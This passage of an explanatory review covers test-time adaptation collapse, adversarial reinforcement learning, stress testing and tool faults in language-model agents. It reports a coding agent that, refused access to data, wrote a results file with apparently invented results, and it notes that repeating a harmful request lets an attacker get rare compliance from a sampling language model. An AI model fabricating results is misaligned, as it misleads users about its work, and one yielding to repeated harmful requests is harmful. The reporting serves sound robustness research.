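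Gradual change did not prevent these methods from collapsing, although Marsden and colleagues had argued that models adapt more easily to small changes. CCC is also ten times as long as CIN-C, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether gradual change helped or harmed. The length is the more likely cause of the collapse, because errors had more time to build up. Models never collapsed in these tests when only their batch statistics were replaced. That step has no updates to accumulate, and the random label order keeps the batches representative.

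### A model that simply starts again

RDumb uses the same entropy loss as ETA but restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. These resets alone raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1 to 38.9 percent. With ResNet-50, RDumb also scored higher on CIN-C and CCC than every more elaborate method that Press and colleagues tested. EATA, which adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from the original weights, came closest. When eight other networks were tested on CCC-Medium, EATA beat RDumb on two of them, by at most 0.4 points, but it collapsed with one vision transformer.

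Newer methods can still collapse. In Lim and colleagues' tests, the 2025 method PALM scored 1.6 percent on CCC-Easy, compared with 33.9 percent for the unadapted model. Adding COME, also from 2025, to the ROID method reduced accuracy from 49.9 to 0.1 percent.

Lim and colleagues also used resets but timed them according to the model's predictions. Their method measures how strongly a batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes and triggers a reset when this concentration exceeds its recent average. The reset restores only the layers nearest the output, and it restores more of them when the rise is sharper. A penalty helps the model recover earlier learning. On CCC-Hard, ROID's accuracy was 12.5 percent alone, 15.4 percent with RDumb's regular resets and 22.2 percent with the new method. On the other two difficulties, regular resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy.

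The method's developers reported these gains. They chose its settings on a small held-out part of CCC-Hard, where it gained most. Another method, ReservoirTTA, did better than it on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium when the researchers combined each with EATA.

The best reset interval may depend on the timing of the changes. Lim and colleagues also made a version of CCC in which each corruption lasts for a random time. On the hard stream with fixed durations, regular resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 percent. With random durations, resets lowered it from 16.5 to 16.0 percent. The researchers conclude that fixed reset schedules work poorly when changes are unpredictable. But the advantage of resetting disappeared mainly because ROID without resets did much better on the new stream, and the comparison used only one random seed.

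Resets also discard learning that could be useful when a corruption returns. When four corruption types repeated 20 times, ROID's accuracy barely changed with regular resets, from 35.6 percent on the first visit to 35.8 percent on the last. Without resets it rose from 35.3 to 38.0 percent, and with the selective resets it rose from 35.7 to 43.0 percent. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) proposes a benchmark in which groups of related corruptions, such as types of blur, recur in cycles.

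### When adaptation takes too long

All these tests wait for the model to finish adapting before they supply the next batch. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, remove this allowance. They tested nine methods with ResNet-50 on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, using three scoring rules:

- **Hard deadlines.** Batches arrive at fixed intervals. One batch can wait while the model is busy, but a newer arrival replaces it. The score is the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on them.
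- **Delay penalties.** Every prediction counts, but its value falls as the user waits. It halves when the wait reaches a set threshold, between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds.
- **A time budget.** The model can spend between 1 and 32 extra seconds adapting to each corruption, after which its parameters stay fixed.

The three rules have 16 settings in total, which gives 240 evaluations per method. The table shows each method's average accuracy without a time limit, its time per batch, and how often under the time limits it fell below the unadapted model and how often it ranked first.

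| | Accuracy without limit (%) | Time per batch (ms) | Below unadapted (of 240) | Ranked first (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 38.7 | – | 0 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 38.8 | 0 | 9 |
| LAME | 17.4 | 40.3 | 240 | 0 |
| AdaBN | 31.7 | 41.1 | 17 | 55 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 97.1 | 63 | 0 |
| ETA | 48.4 | 97.7 | 57 | 103 |
| SHOT-IM | 42.4 | 121.0 | 40 | 26 |
| DeYO | 48.8 | 129.7 | 65 | 18 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 160.1 | 79 | 29 |
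| SAR | 44.1 | 195.2 | 109 | 0 |

Without a time limit, CMF had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but it ranked first in only 12 percent of the timed evaluations. ETA, which never ranked first without a limit, did so in 43 percent of the timed evaluations. ETA's advantage was greatest under moderate time pressure.

Under the tightest deadline, a batch arrived every 39.9 milliseconds. ETA processed 41.0 percent of the batches with 45.6 percent accuracy, for a score of 18.7 percent. AdaBN, which re-estimates the normalisation statistics but makes no entropy updates, was right on only 31.7 percent of the images it processed, but it processed 97.2 percent of the batches and scored 30.8 percent.

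Sreeram and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the timed and untimed results, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the corruptions, it rose from −0.19 under the tightest deadline to 0.97 under the loosest, and from −0.51 to 0.89 across the delay penalties. For time budgets, it rose from −0.54 with one second to 0.95 with 32 seconds.

Some failures came from implementation details. With a one-second budget, five of the six methods that update parameters by gradient steps fell to 0.1 percent accuracy once adaptation stopped, the level of random guessing. These methods had discarded the training statistics and processed too few batches to replace them. When the researchers kept those statistics for ETA, its score under impulse noise rose from 0.5 to 22.7 percent.

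Tempora's streams present labels in random order, and every method restarts for each corruption. The results therefore concern speed, and the rankings may not apply to correlated streams. LAME did worse than the unadapted model in all 240 evaluations, but beat it on all three of NOTE's correlated streams. The deadline rule also has inputs arrive at regular intervals, and Sreeram and colleagues leave bursts for later work.

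### Are these streams any more realistic?

These streams arguably replace one artificial assumption with another. Cameras do not sort images by class, and real weather does not vary in a way that holds a ResNet-50 at 17 percent accuracy. CCC changes its corruption gradually, but every image is a new photograph with a random crop, whereas consecutive frames of a driving video show much the same scene, usually in the same weather. Real batches can also mix conditions, for example when one model serves several cameras. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, lists such mixed batches as a separate challenge, along with very small batches and changing label frequencies.

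The artificial streams are still useful for finding causes. Reordering the same images isolates the effect of label order, and holding the difficulty steady makes a decline over time easier to detect. The streams don't show how often such conditions occur or how much accuracy a deployed system would lose.

Newer benchmarks cover more combinations. Sreeram and colleagues describe UniTTA, a 2025 benchmark that generates 36 kinds of stream from a Markov chain, a type of model testers also use for bursts and regimes. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses several controlled streams to test methods that exploit sample order. One stream has independent samples, which shows whether these methods lose accuracy when there is no order to exploit.

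Gong and colleagues also tested recorded sequences. For driving, they used KITTI, a dataset of road frames in their natural order, and a version of it with simulated rain. The other two recordings contain sensor data from people going about their daily lives, with different people in the training and test sets. The table shows error rates in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| | Driving in simulated rain | Physical activity (HARTH) | Daily behaviour (ExtraSensory) |
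|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 12.3 ± 2.3 | 62.6 ± 8.5 | 50.2 ± 2.2 |
| New statistics for each batch | 35.4 ± 0.5 | 68.6 ± 1.1 | 56.0 ± 0.9 |
| Tent | 39.6 ± 0.2 | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 56.0 ± 0.8 |
| NOTE | 10.9 ± 3.6 | 51.0 ± 5.6 | 45.4 ± 2.6 |

Tent more than tripled the errors on the driving frames, so the failure also occurs outside artificial label orders. However, Tent's 1.5-point increase in error on the activity data and NOTE's improvement on the driving frames are both small compared with the variation between runs.

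Gong and colleagues take the similar pattern of results as a sign that the recordings are temporally correlated, but they report no results on shuffled frames. The unadapted model already classified 88 percent of the rainy frames correctly, so even in random order, adaptation could have lowered accuracy far more than it could have raised it. Running Tent on the same 7,800 test frames in shuffled order would show how much of the damage came from the order.

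## Searching for the most damaging sequence of perturbations

A random test can miss a harmful sequence because the sequence is rare. Suppose a robot gets a push to the left or right with equal probability at every step, and falls only after 20 pushes in a row in the same direction. The chance of that in any given 20 steps is 2/2²⁰, or about one in 524,000. A tester who suspects the weakness can run that sequence directly. Otherwise, an algorithm can look for it by trying perturbations, measuring the damage and trying more perturbations like the ones that did harm.

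An algorithm that searches for the most damaging sequence of perturbations is called an adversary. Gu and colleagues used a language model as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to observe. On a simulated four-legged robot, these false states reduced the reward more than uniform random noise from the same range did.

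### Limits on size and on change

An adversary without limits could replace every input with nonsense, so testers give it a budget. The usual budget limits the size of each perturbation:

‖dₜ‖ ≤ ε

This allows a full-strength wind from the left at one step and from the right at the next. A temporally coupled budget also limits the change between steps:

‖dₜ − dₜ₋₁‖ ≤ κ

If κ = ε/5, the wind takes at least ten steps to swing from full strength on one side to full strength on the other. If κ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect, because two perturbations of size ε can't differ by more than 2ε.

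The coupled budget limits how fast a perturbation can change but, unlike an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, doesn't fix its correlation time or marginal distribution. A constant perturbation and a slow oscillation both satisfy the budget.

### A game between agent and adversary

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, introduced this budget together with a training method called GRAD. GRAD treats training as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever reward the agent loses. Each side keeps a growing collection of policies:

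1. The algorithm plays every agent policy against every adversary policy and records the average rewards in a table.
2. From the table, it computes an equilibrium, which is a random mixture of policies for each side that neither side can improve on with the policies it has.
3. It trains a new agent policy against the adversary's mixture and adds it to the agent's collection.
4. It trains a new adversary policy against the agent's mixture, within both limits, and adds it to the adversary's collection.
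5. It updates the table and repeats the process until new policies bring almost no gain.

The agent therefore has to cope with many past attacks instead of only the latest one. Liang and colleagues prove that the process reaches an approximate equilibrium, but only when the task has a finite set of actions and each new policy is close to the best possible reply. The simulated robots in their experiments have continuous actions, so the proof doesn't cover them.

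The five robots were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The step limit κ was ε/5, or ε/10 for some of the simpler robots. The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds and reported the agent with the median robustness. They then trained adversaries from scratch against each finished agent. Under coupled attacks on the observed state, GRAD's average reward was 45 percent higher than the strongest baseline's.

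The advantage was smaller under a variant of the attack, which applied the step limit to the mean of the last ten perturbations. The table shows average rewards:

| | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
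| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

PA-ATLA-PPO alternates between training an agent and training a single adversary. WocaR-PPO trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case reward, without a learned adversary. Part of GRAD's lead may come from longer training, since its agents trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the PA-ATLA-PPO agents for 2 or 10 million.

### Why a tighter limit can produce a stronger attack

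Every coupled attack also satisfies the uncoupled budget, so the best uncoupled attack must do at least as much damage as the best coupled one. Liang and colleagues report that coupled attacks can do more damage than uncoupled ones. When this happens in an experiment, the search for an uncoupled attack has missed a stronger one.

The researchers' own test of different step limits shows this. Against WocaR-PPO, the adversary did well with a step limit of 0.02, but the agent's reward rose as they loosened the limit. The attack found at 0.02 was still allowed under every looser limit, so the later searches failed to find an attack as good as one already known.

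Liang and colleagues point out that a smaller search space is easier to explore. Suppose a perturbation is a single number with 21 possible levels from −ε to ε. Over 100 steps, there are about 10¹³² uncoupled sequences. With κ = ε/5, the adversary has at most five choices after the first step, which leaves about 10⁷⁰ sequences. The kind of sequence that remains probably matters too. A learning adversary starts by trying perturbations more or less at random, and the step limit steers it towards lasting pushes, which add up instead of cancelling out.

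The coupled attack that exposes WocaR-PPO's weakness also fits within the uncoupled budget that the agent was meant to withstand, so the weakness is not specific to coupled attacks. The agent's score under the "strongest" uncoupled attack therefore overstated its robustness. A tester can correct such scores without new runs by reporting, for each limit, the lowest reward found under that limit or any tighter one. Even the corrected score only shows that the worst case is at least that bad. An agent can also score well because its weaknesses are hard to find, which may explain some of GRAD's lead.

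### A limit that loosens during the attack

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply coupled attacks to constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. The cost might count how often a robot crosses a boundary. Their step limit changes during the run:

κₜ = κₜ₋₁ + α‖dₜ₋₁‖, with α between 0 and 1

The limit can only grow, and it grows faster after large perturbations. This growth is meant to represent attacks that intensify over time. But with α = 0.1 and perturbations of full size, the limit rises from ε/5 to 2ε in 18 steps, after which the attack is no longer coupled.

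The training method, also called TCRL, estimates the highest future cost an attack could cause and keeps this estimate below a threshold. The estimate allows any perturbation up to size ε at each step, regardless of the previous one, so it describes an uncoupled attack. To make rewards harder for an attacker to predict, TCRL also limits how strongly they correlate over time and how quickly their distribution changes.

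Xu and colleagues tested two simulated robots, a ball and a car, on two tasks. The table shows safety costs averaged over 50 episodes and ten seeds. The coupled attack is designed to lower reward and raise cost, while the uncoupled attack is designed only to raise cost, within the same size limit.

| | No robust training, coupled attack | Trained on the uncoupled attack, coupled attack | TCRL, coupled attack | TCRL, uncoupled attack |
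|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Car, run | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

TCRL clearly reduced the cost for the ball. The claimed reduction of "up to 190.77 times" comes from the car's run task, where a baseline trained on random noise had a cost of 34.52 and TCRL had 0.18. The ratio is huge because 0.18 is so small. On the same task, TCRL's cost differed from that of the baseline trained on the uncoupled attack by only 0.18, less than the standard deviation of either result.

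The uncoupled attack caused TCRL three to four times as much cost on every task as the coupled attack, even though the coupled attack is the one called "worst-case". TCRL's reward was also 6 to 18 percent higher under the coupled attack than with no attack. The attacker's stated aim is to minimise reward minus a fraction of the cost, but judging by the totals, it would have done better on all four tasks by not attacking. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy, which gives up some reward in normal conditions. Whatever the reason, the results don't establish how TCRL performs against the strongest coupled attack, and they include no comparison with GRAD.

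### A limited number of bad steps

Another way to restrict an adversary is to limit how often it can act. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) develops this idea for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model includes a probability for each next state and a reward for each action. In practice these are estimates, so a robust method chooses the policy with the best result in the worst plausible case. A method that chooses the worst case separately for every state is too cautious, because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once.

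Mannor and colleagues instead allow at most D departures from the estimated values. Setting D to 0 ignores uncertainty, while setting it to the number of steps assumes the worst case at every step.

A small calculated example shows the difference. Over ten days, a bold rule earns 10 on a normal day and loses 10 on a bad one, while a cautious rule earns 6 and 2:

| Bad days allowed | Bold rule | Cautious rule |
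|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | 40 | 48 |
| 10 | −100 | 20 |

A method that assumes ten bad days always chooses the cautious rule, which is the better choice only if there are at least three.

If the agent notices each departure after it happens, the best policy can be computed backwards from the last step. The calculation adds the number of remaining departures, d, to the state s:

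v(s, d) = the maximum over actions of the smaller of
(a) the expected value under normal conditions, with d departures left
(b) the expected value under the worst departure, with d − 1 left

When d = 0, only (a) applies. Computing time grows in proportion to D. If the affected states are instead fixed in advance and the agent can't observe them, the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves all large cases efficiently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies another form of coupling, in which changes to a shared set of factors alter many transition probabilities together.

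Mannor and colleagues simulated a shop over 100 days. It usually averaged 10 customers a day, but on random days a rush of 20 arrived. Policies designed for a suitable number of rushes, D, such as the expected number, did about as well as the best policy computed using the probability of a rush. Policies designed for no rushes or for one every day did worse.

The budget allows bursts, since all D departures can come in a row. But Mannor and colleagues' formula for choosing D assumes that departures are independent. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 5 percent chance of a departure. To keep departures within the budget in at least 95 percent of runs, the formula gives D = 11. Fewer than 1 percent of runs exceed 11 departures if departures are independent, but about 15 percent do under the two-state burst model with the same rate and a mean burst length of 20. The tester therefore needs a model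 of bursts to choose D, even though the method works without one once D is set.

### The most likely way to fail

A budget treats every permitted sequence alike, however improbable it is. Adaptive stress testing searches instead for the most likely sequence that leads to failure. Aviation researchers used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on avoiding nearby aircraft, to find simulated encounters that ended in near-collisions. The method has four parts:

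- **State.** The simulator holds the positions and speeds of everything involved, as well as the memory of the system under test.
- **Disturbance.** At each step, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement by another aircraft.
- **Reward.** The algorithm earns the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so unlikely choices cost more. If the run ends without a failure, it also gets a large penalty, which is usually smaller for near misses.
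- **Output.** The result is a complete sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, which engineers can replay.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring sequence is the most probable failure the algorithm has found. The probabilities come from the tester's disturbance model, so using a different model can change which failure scores highest.

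As a calculated example, suppose a car measures its distance to a pedestrian over ten frames, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. It can fail in two ways. It brakes too late if the errors add up to 15 or more. It loses track of the pedestrian if the error changes by 5 or more between neighbouring frames. The table gives the probability of each failure under independent errors and under AR(1) errors with a correlation time of 4 frames:

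| Failure | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes too late | 1 in 950,000 | 1 in 55 |
| Loses track of the pedestrian | 1 in 280 | less than 1 in a trillion |

Each error has the same distribution in both models. If errors are independent, the most likely failing sequence is a sudden jump, such as an error of −2.5 followed by one of 2.5. If they are correlated, it is a lasting overestimate of the distance. A team that assumes independence would fix the tracking program and dismiss the late braking as a one-in-a-million event.

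The two kinds of search therefore complement each other. A budgeted adversary can find a failure that the disturbance model wrongly rates as almost impossible, but it can't estimate how likely that failure is.

### Repeating one successful input

An attacker may not need a sequence of different perturbations. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attack that submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong and then submits that image again and again. If the error rate is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m attempts, the error rate under attack is therefore about

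(m − 1/r) / m

For a classifier with 2 percent error on CIFAR-10, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake. Over 10,000 attempts, the classifier is wrong more than 99 percent of the time, even though the attacker alters no pixels. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5 percent, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000.

Here the attacker uses the model's earlier answers to choose later inputs, so it can find one misclassified image and repeat it for most of the stream. This lowers a fixed model's average accuracy, which reordering the same inputs cannot do. Training against small perturbations doesn't prevent this attack as long as the model still misclassifies some ordinary images.

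The attack is more practical when failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker. In one of Goodfellow's examples, someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance could be arrested after several failed attempts. By contrast, someone trying to get a fake image past an automatic detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, then spread the one that passes.

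Randomizing a model's answers offers only limited protection. If the model draws its answer for each image from fixed probabilities, any image whose correct class is not the most likely answer has less than a 50 percent chance of being classified correctly. Repeating that image therefore produces errors more than half the time. The attacker only needs longer to estimate which images have the highest error rates. Randomness helps more against an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, because that answer may be rare.

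Randomness in a model's answers can increase the risk when an attacker needs only one success. If a language model samples its answers and complies with a harmful request 1 percent of the time, an attacker who repeats the request 300 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Goodfellow argues that the model has to keep changing during use. His simplest example remembers every input and declines to answer any it has seen before, which keeps the error rate under this attack at or below r. He presents it only as a demonstration. It would reject legitimate repeats, such as the same email sent to two people, and an attacker could avoid it by making small changes to the image. Someone with a copy of the model could also collect thousands of different inputs that it gets wrong in advance, then use each one once.

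More ambitious versions would update the model's parameters, but Goodfellow warned that training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model. Tent and ETA later collapsed on long image streams, which supports that warning, even though nobody had chosen the images to cause harm. An attacker who controls the inputs could also influence what such a model learns.

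## Lasting and intermittent tool faults in language-model agents

A language-model agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, but its context window, the text the model reads before each step, serves as memory. When the model requests a call to a tool, such as a search service or a database, a program runs the call and adds the result to the context window. Because each new step includes the earlier history, one faulty result can affect many later decisions.

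### How a tool call fails

Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the messages between them. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It can inject these faults:

- **Error message.** The agent receives an error instead of a result.
- **Delay.** The reply arrives 30 seconds late.
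- **Silence.** No reply ever arrives.
- **Malformed result.** The reply has the wrong data type, such as a number where the agent expects text.
- **Wrong result in the right format.** A mild version changes single characters in about 8 percent of the words. A stronger version replaces about 35 percent of the words.

Wrong content from a tool is often harder for an agent to handle than an error message, which at least gives the agent a reason to try something else. *AgentCheck* (2026) put five agent configurations through ten trials for each type of fault. The configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 trials for the four faults in running a tool, and 4.2 to 5.2 for the four faults in data quality.

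### Retry, wait or change the plan

A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone fixes its cause, so the agent has to use another tool, change its plan or tell the user that it can't finish. A transient fault soon disappears on its own, and an immediate retry is usually enough. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in bursts, and the agent should wait during a burst, as in the earlier retry calculation.

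An agent has to choose how to respond to a fault without knowing how long it will last. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples. A data service that returns "503", a code for temporary unavailability, may work on the next attempt. An editing tool that rejects a call because a field is empty will reject the same call every time, but will accept a corrected one. A service that requires an access token the agent lacks will reject every call. Other messages, such as "file not found", can have several causes.

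### A fault profile from public bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues wanted the mix of faults in their test to reflect real failures, so in September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools and up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each. After filtering, 57,240 discussion threads remained. GPT-4o classified each thread by the type of failure and its persistence. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads, with high agreement.

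Most threads described no failure. Of the 13,824 threads with a usable classification, 91.3 percent described permanent faults, 8.0 percent intermittent ones and 0.75 percent transient ones. Permanent error messages alone made up 65.6 percent.

Public reports over-represent permanent faults. Developers can reproduce a permanent fault, describe it and ask for a fix, but they rarely report a failure that disappears within a minute. For example, if developers were 20 times as likely to report a permanent fault as either of the other kinds, the true share of permanent faults would be about 34 percent, not the reported 91 percent. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the mix as a stress profile. They compare it with software faults from NASA missions, but only 61 percent of those were reproducible, well below 91 percent.

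### What the faults did to the agents

The experiment used two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each ran in three agent frameworks: the planning loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain. Each pairing of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing messages through unchanged, and with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the answers.

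Injected faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, counting unfinished runs as zero. The drop came mainly from poor answers rather than unfinished runs. With faults, 93 percent of runs finished, compared with 98 percent when the injector was idle. Among runs that finished under both conditions, the score still fell by 57 percent.

However, the settings left the agents little chance to recover. MCP-Injector draws a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to any tool. In most runs, neither retrying nor switching tools could help. If the fault was a permanent error message, the agent could only report the problem or answer from memory.

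The scoring did not reliably favour the honest choice. In one run, the agent scored zero after reporting that it couldn't reach a map-search tool and offering to try another approach. In another, the agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3 for task completion. Agents skipped their tools in this way in 21 of 450 runs without faults, compared with 27 under faults.

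The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score. The estimated difference between the two models' shares was −0.009, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to 0.37, which is too wide to rule out a moderate advantage for either model. The larger model also finished fewer tasks under faults, 91.1 percent versus 95.6 percent, but about half of that gap existed without faults.

The frameworks differed in what the agent did after a failed call:

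| | Tool calls per run | Called the same tool (%) | Called another tool (%) | Stopped calling tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 8.3 | 21 | 68 | 11 |
| LangChain | 2.5 | 24 | 33 | 44 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1.9 | 18 | 33 | 49 |

The MCP-Bench loop plans a new list of calls in every round, so it can easily switch tools. Faults reduced its score by about 0.9 points more than LangChain's, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.048, without correction for multiple comparisons). The loop also encountered more faults because it made more calls.

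The MCP-Bench loop records the model's reasoning in each round. In the records that the researchers examined, the larger model never correctly worked out whether a fault was permanent or transient. It often assumed that it had used the wrong parameters and tried a slightly different call. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, across all frameworks, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest series had 12 retries.

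### Why there are no separate results for intermittent faults

The experiment can't show whether permanent faults do more harm than intermittent ones, because almost every fault that occurred was permanent:

| | Share of the fault profile (%) | Faults that occurred | Share of those faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 91.3 | 1,896 | 99.5 |
| Intermittent | 8.0 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Transient | 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |

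A permanent fault is counted again at every later call, which raises the share of permanent faults. The schedule made intermittent faults very rare. Once MCP-Injector draws an intermittent error, it keeps it for 4.3 calls on average, but each of those calls has only a 2.2 percent chance of failing, so fewer than one such episode in ten produces any fault. The median run also had only two tool calls.

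The 2.2 percent comes from a formula for a two-state chain:

chance of starting to fail = chance of recovering × (intermittent reports / permanent reports) = 0.3 × 669 / 9,075

In that chain, a tool that started failing would keep failing for 3.3 calls on average. The released injector instead makes each call fail independently with a probability of 2.2 percent, so the bursts disappear. The formula is also doubtful because it sets the share of time that an intermittent fault is active by the number of reports that describe intermittent faults, which doesn't measure how often a faulty tool fails.

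The random seed and the agent's sequence of calls together determine the faults, so another tester can repeat a schedule. But an agent that makes a different number of calls may encounter different faults even with the same seed.

### Fresh draws and fixed schedules

*ReliabilityBench* draws a new random number for every tool call. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The faults include timeouts, rate limits, partial replies, outdated data and changed data formats. At the medium setting, 15 to 20 percent of calls fail.

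In the published algorithm, the entry that specifies whether a retry can succeed only determines whether the agent receives an error message or an altered result. Either way, the algorithm makes a new random draw for the next call, so even a "suspended" account may work again immediately.

Faults at the medium setting lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls, and by 10 points for Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81 percent) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67 percent). If faults were drawn independently for each call, a single blind retry would succeed 80 to 85 percent of the time, so ReAct could have recovered this often without understanding the fault. The difference between the two designs could also be due to chance. The benchmark's best-known result, a drop from 96.9 to 88.1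 percent, comes from rewording the tasks.

An agent also depends on the service that runs its model. According to AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the project page of a fault-injection toolkit, the toolkit alters the model's replies instead of the tools' replies. It has six basic faults: errors, timeouts, empty replies, truncated replies, garbled text and the wrong format. Each can follow one of four schedules. The last column gives the number of faults expected in a run of ten model calls:

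| Schedule | Rule | Faults in ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One call fails | 1 |
| Intermittent | Each call fails with a probability of 30 percent | 3 on average |
| Burst | The first three calls fail | 3 |
| Persistent | Every call fails | 10 |

The developers ran five agent systems with four models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, faults lowered MapCoder's score by an average of 48.6 percentage points when the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. MapCoder passes work from a planner to a coder and then to a debugger. Three systems with other designs lost between 18 and 24 points. Of the four fault schedules, persistent faults did the most harm, lowering scores by up to 62 points.

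The figures on the project page show that the systems' ranking depends on the model, although the page claims that it is the same with every model. MAD, a debating system, lost more than the iterative system EvoMAC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (24.2 and 18.5 points) but less with GPT-5.2 (18.3 and 23.5 points). Only MapCoder ranks in the same place, last, with all four models.

The four schedules don't isolate the effect of persistence, because most of them also change the number of faults. Burst and intermittent faults are the closest to a fair comparison, since both average three faults in ten calls. But in a run of 30 calls, the intermittent schedule would average nine faults, while the burst schedule would still produce three. The burst also always comes at the start of the run, so its effect could be due to its timing.

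None of the agent studies described here varies the length of bursts while holding the fault rate fixed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, for example, varies only the rate. The retry calculation's prediction that bursts help agents without retries and hurt agents that rely on retries therefore remains untested on real agents.

### Telling the agent what to do next

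Agents recover better when they have information about the type of fault. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They stopped each conversation just after a failed tool call, varied how the error reached the model, and recorded the model's next action.

When the error appeared in its usual place, inside the tool's reply, five of the first six models retried the call after a transient fault in at most 37 percent of cases. The researchers then removed the failed exchange and restated the error in a note at the end of the user's request. With the note, the same five models almost always responded correctly, both to transient errors and to errors they could fix by changing the call.

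Removing the exchange made two Llama models much less likely to stop when an error was impossible to fix. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95 percent of these cases with the original conversation, but in only 2 percent with the exchange removed. When the researchers kept the exchange and put the same note, with advice, into a new user message, it stopped in every case. The other models gained little from this version, and one did slightly worse.

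Woo and colleagues then built this version into the program that runs the model. The program detects an error, classifies it and adds advice such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed". On ToolMaze, a benchmark with tool failures, this raised success on tasks with open errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, success under transient faults rose from 3 to 43 percent. There was no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which scores the final state after several rounds of conversation.

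On ToolMaze, a program that knew the exact fault did better by another 17 to 19 points. The automatic classifier gave correct advice for only 30 percent of the open errors and no advice for most of the rest. The two programs also placed their advice differently, so the gap doesn't only reflect the value of knowing the fault.

In a small test with a coding agent, a data service permanently refused access. With the added advice, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 67 percent of runs with one model and 50 percent with the other. It wrote a results file in 33 and 50 percent of runs, respectively, and must have invented the results because it never received the data.

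These experiments mostly test whether a model follows advice. They show less about whether it can recognise a lasting fault unaided.

### When the action worked but the reply was lost

An action can succeed even if the reply is lost, so a transient fault can cause permanent damage when an agent retries. For example, if an agent updates a support ticket and doesn't receive the confirmation, a retry may update the ticket twice.

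*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The full version of the software gives each action a fixed identity so that the target system can recognise repeats. It also records each action before sending it and checks the target system after a crash.

In 200 trials with crashes or duplicate requests, three simpler versions each repeated the action 117 times, and the full version never did. When replies were lost or late, the simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. All of these repeats were added alerts or ticket updates. For the third kind of action, changing a case's status, the target checked the old status and rejected the second request.

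Recognising repeats was not enough for full recovery. One version prevented duplicates but didn't check the target after a crash, so it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place in any of the 100 trials where the crash came after the action. The full version could determine this, but it handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses from 24 constructed cases, so the results apply to the surrounding software, not to how often a model decides to retry. Woo and colleagues recommend retrying only actions that the agent can safely repeat.

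### Mistakes that stay in the context window

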